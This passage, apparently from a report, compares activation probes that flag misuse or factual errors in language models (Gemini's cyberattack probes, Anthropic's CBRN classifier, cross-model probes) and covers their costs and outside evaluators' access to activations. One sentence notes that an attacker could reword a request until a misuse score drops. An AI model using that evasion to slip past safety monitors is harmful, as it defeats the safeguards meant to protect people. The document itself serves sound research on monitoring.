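Companies that hold a closed model's weights can also use Orgad and colleagues' approach, which they describe as limited to open-source models. Google can read every hidden state that Gemini computes, and Anthropic can do the same with Claude. Their customers can't, and neither can outside researchers unless the company gives them access.

Both companies have published work on probes for their own models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on its findings for the misuse probes it runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every request. Using a probe and sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth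 of the cost, although the error rates are very uncertain.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar Anthropic system that detects attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model answers. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model also assesses the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In December 2025, the researchers tested the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which runs alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second model, and the system flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal. The system used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

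The probe itself accounts for almost none of that computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

OpenAI also runs misuse classifiers while some of its models generate text, and the classifiers can pause an answer for several seconds. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes them but doesn't specify whether they read activations or only text.

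All these systems detect misuse, not factual errors. The results from Google and Anthropic show that a developer can afford to run a probe on all its traffic, but a correctness probe might not save as much. Misuse is rare, so Anthropic's expensive second stage handles few exchanges, and only about 1 in 110 of those leads to a refusal. Wrong answers are much more common. In the earlier example, where a probe flagged 285 of 1,000 answers, a second stage would check 28.5% of the traffic, about five times the share at Anthropic. The remedies also differ, because refusing is enough for a dangerous request, but a wrong answer still has to be replaced.

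### An open model as the reader

A customer can run a closed model's answer through an open-weight model and apply a probe to the open-weight model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes lost little accuracy on text from other models. But all five models they tested were open-weight, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how well the probes would work on text from a leading closed model.

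One result from Obeso and colleagues suggests that probes would do worse on text from a leading closed model. All the probes were better at detecting errors in text from smaller models than from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model's text may contain correct facts that the model processing it hasn't learned, so the probe can't distinguish them from made-up ones. A leading closed model has probably learned many more such facts than any model in the experiment.

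Even if the probe worked equally well on such text, a larger share of its flags would be false alarms, because a better model makes fewer errors. Suppose the probe catches 72% of invented names and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones, as Obeso and colleagues' LoRA version did on Llama-3.3-70B's own answers. If 30 of 100 names are invented, the probe flags about 22 invented names and 7 genuine ones, so about three-quarters of its flags are right. If only 5 are invented, it flags about 4 invented names and 10 genuine ones, so only about a quarter are right. The customer could still use those flags to decide which names to look up, but withholding or rewriting every flagged name would do more harm than good in many uses.

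A probe on a second model reads that model's knowledge, so it can't show when the closed model has the right answer in its hidden states but writes a wrong one. This matters less for correcting errors. The second model might even help catch mistakes that the closed model makes repeatedly and with high confidence, as long as the two don't share the same misconception, though models trained on similar text probably share many.

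Villuri and colleagues report an even stronger result across model families, but it is weaker evidence for this use. On the logic questions that Qwen3-0.6B always answered with YES, a probe on the hidden states of Phi-3.5, a larger open model, reportedly reached an AUROC of 0.990. They say the probe was trained on Qwen and applied to Phi, but the two models' hidden states have different lengths, and they don't explain in the main text how the same probe weights could fit both. Phi also read the original premises and conclusion, not an answer that Qwen had written.

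For an operator, Phi's own answers matter more than how the researchers transferred the probe. Phi answered 92.1% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and its logit margin had an AUROC of 0.963. An operator with access to Phi could therefore correct most of Qwen's errors without a probe by using Phi's answers instead. Before building a probe on a second model, an operator should check whether that model can answer the question itself or judge the answer in words. The models Obeso and colleagues studied were poor at judging sentences from their own long answers when asked in words, so there is a stronger case for using a probe there.

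Reading the closed model's text with a second model requires the customer to run an extra pass through another large model. That pass is faster than writing an answer because the second model can process the finished text all at once. A probe inside the closed model would use activations that the provider's servers already compute.

### Substitutes that don't need an open model

Repeated sampling works with any model that gives varied answers, so on tasks where a majority vote performs well, customers lose little by not having a probe. However, OpenAI removes the temperature setting when a GPT-6 model reasons, so customers can't raise it to get more varied answers.

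When a provider returns output probabilities, these can close much of the remaining gap on yes-or-no questions, but probably less on open-ended ones.

A provider could also run a correctness probe on its own servers and return the score with each answer. Customers could then flag, withhold or select answers without seeing the hidden states or weights, and the probe would add very little to the cost of an answer. A numerical score would be more useful than a warning label because customers could set their own thresholds.

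A provider might not want to offer such a score, because it would mark some of the provider's own answers as unreliable, and customers might blame the provider for wrong answers that scored well. Customers would also have to trust the provider to announce changes to the model or probe, because either could change what a score of 0.8 means. If a provider offered a misuse score, an attacker could rewrite a request until the score fell. That risk is smaller for a correctness score, because most people who ask a factual question want a right answer.

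The provider can also train the model to make fewer errors, as CASAL and reinforcement learning from feature rewards do, so that customers benefit without running anything. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning from feature rewards depended on a monitor that ran during generation, and the provider would have to keep running that monitor on its servers.

### Running costs for those with access

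Labels are often the largest expense. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic conversations generated from a document that defines harmful and harmless content, and the generation process also supplied the labels. Factual errors are harder to label this way, because someone has to check whether each claim is true. Programs and math problems are easier to label, because software can run the tests or compare the final answers.

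A new model usually needs a new probe, because a probe's weights correspond to directions in one model's hidden states. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in their analysis, but the production system uses those from Sonnet 4.5. The labels may still be reusable. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on text that Llama-3.1-8B had written, and it scored within 0.02 AUROC of a probe trained on Mistral's own text. A developer can therefore run the old labelled text through a new model and fit a new probe without paying for new labels.

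A small update to the model may not require a new probe, since Prasad and colleagues' detection probes worked about as well after training as before. The only way to find out is to test the probe on fresh labelled answers after each update.

A probe can also fail when the model stays the same but the prompts get longer. In the Gemini experiments, an attention probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of the attacks in short prompts but 88% of those in very long ones. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced the 88% to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive, largely because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. A redesigned probe avoided most of that expense by training only on short prompts, and it missed 3% of the attacks in long ones. Developers of correctness probes may face similar expenses when users move from short questions to long documents.

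A probe reads hidden states, so an operator whose serving software returns only text and log-probabilities has to modify or replace it. For a model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, the hidden states take up about 262 kilobytes per token. A 1,000-token answer produces about 262 megabytes, or about 8 megabytes if the probe reads only one layer. It therefore makes more sense to compute the score where the model runs and send out only that number. Cunningham and colleagues' probe smooths its scores with a running average, which requires the server to store only one number between tokens.

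Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but many customers rent one from a hosting company instead. If the host's interface returns only text, they have no more access to the model's internals than customers of a closed model. To use a probe, they would have to run the model themselves or find a host willing to run the probe.

### Switching to an open-weight model

A customer who wants to use a probe can switch from a closed model to an open-weight one, which allows every method in the table. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that lag also applies to the customer's task, the open model may be good enough.

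To see whether the switch reduces errors, the customer has to compare the two models with each using its best available method. Suppose the closed model answers 85% of questions correctly with a majority vote and the open model answers 80% with a vote. The switch then reduces errors only if a probe improves the open model's accuracy by more than 5 points over the vote. In Orgad and colleagues' selection experiment, the probe's gain over the better of greedy decoding and the vote reached 14 points on Winobias but never exceeded 4 on trivia.

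The four-month lag applies to the best open-weight models, but most experiments on correctness probes used models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, many released in 2024 or earlier. There is little direct evidence of how much a probe would add to the largest open models of late 2026. In Villuri and colleagues' yes-or-no tests, the probe's advantage over the logit margin shrank as models improved. If the same happens on other tasks, the open models closest to closed ones in ability may gain the least from probes.

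### Outside evaluators

Outside researchers also need access to a model's hidden states to diagnose its errors, because a probe on a substitute model can't show what information the original encodes. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. It is unclear whether these evaluators will be able to read activations. If they can only exchange text with the model, they will be no more able to run a probe than a customer is.

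A company could give evaluators access to a model's internals without handing over the weights. It could run an evaluator's probe on its own servers and return the scores. The evaluator could then test whether the model encodes correct answers that it doesn't give, but would have to trust the company to run the probe on the same model it offers to the public.
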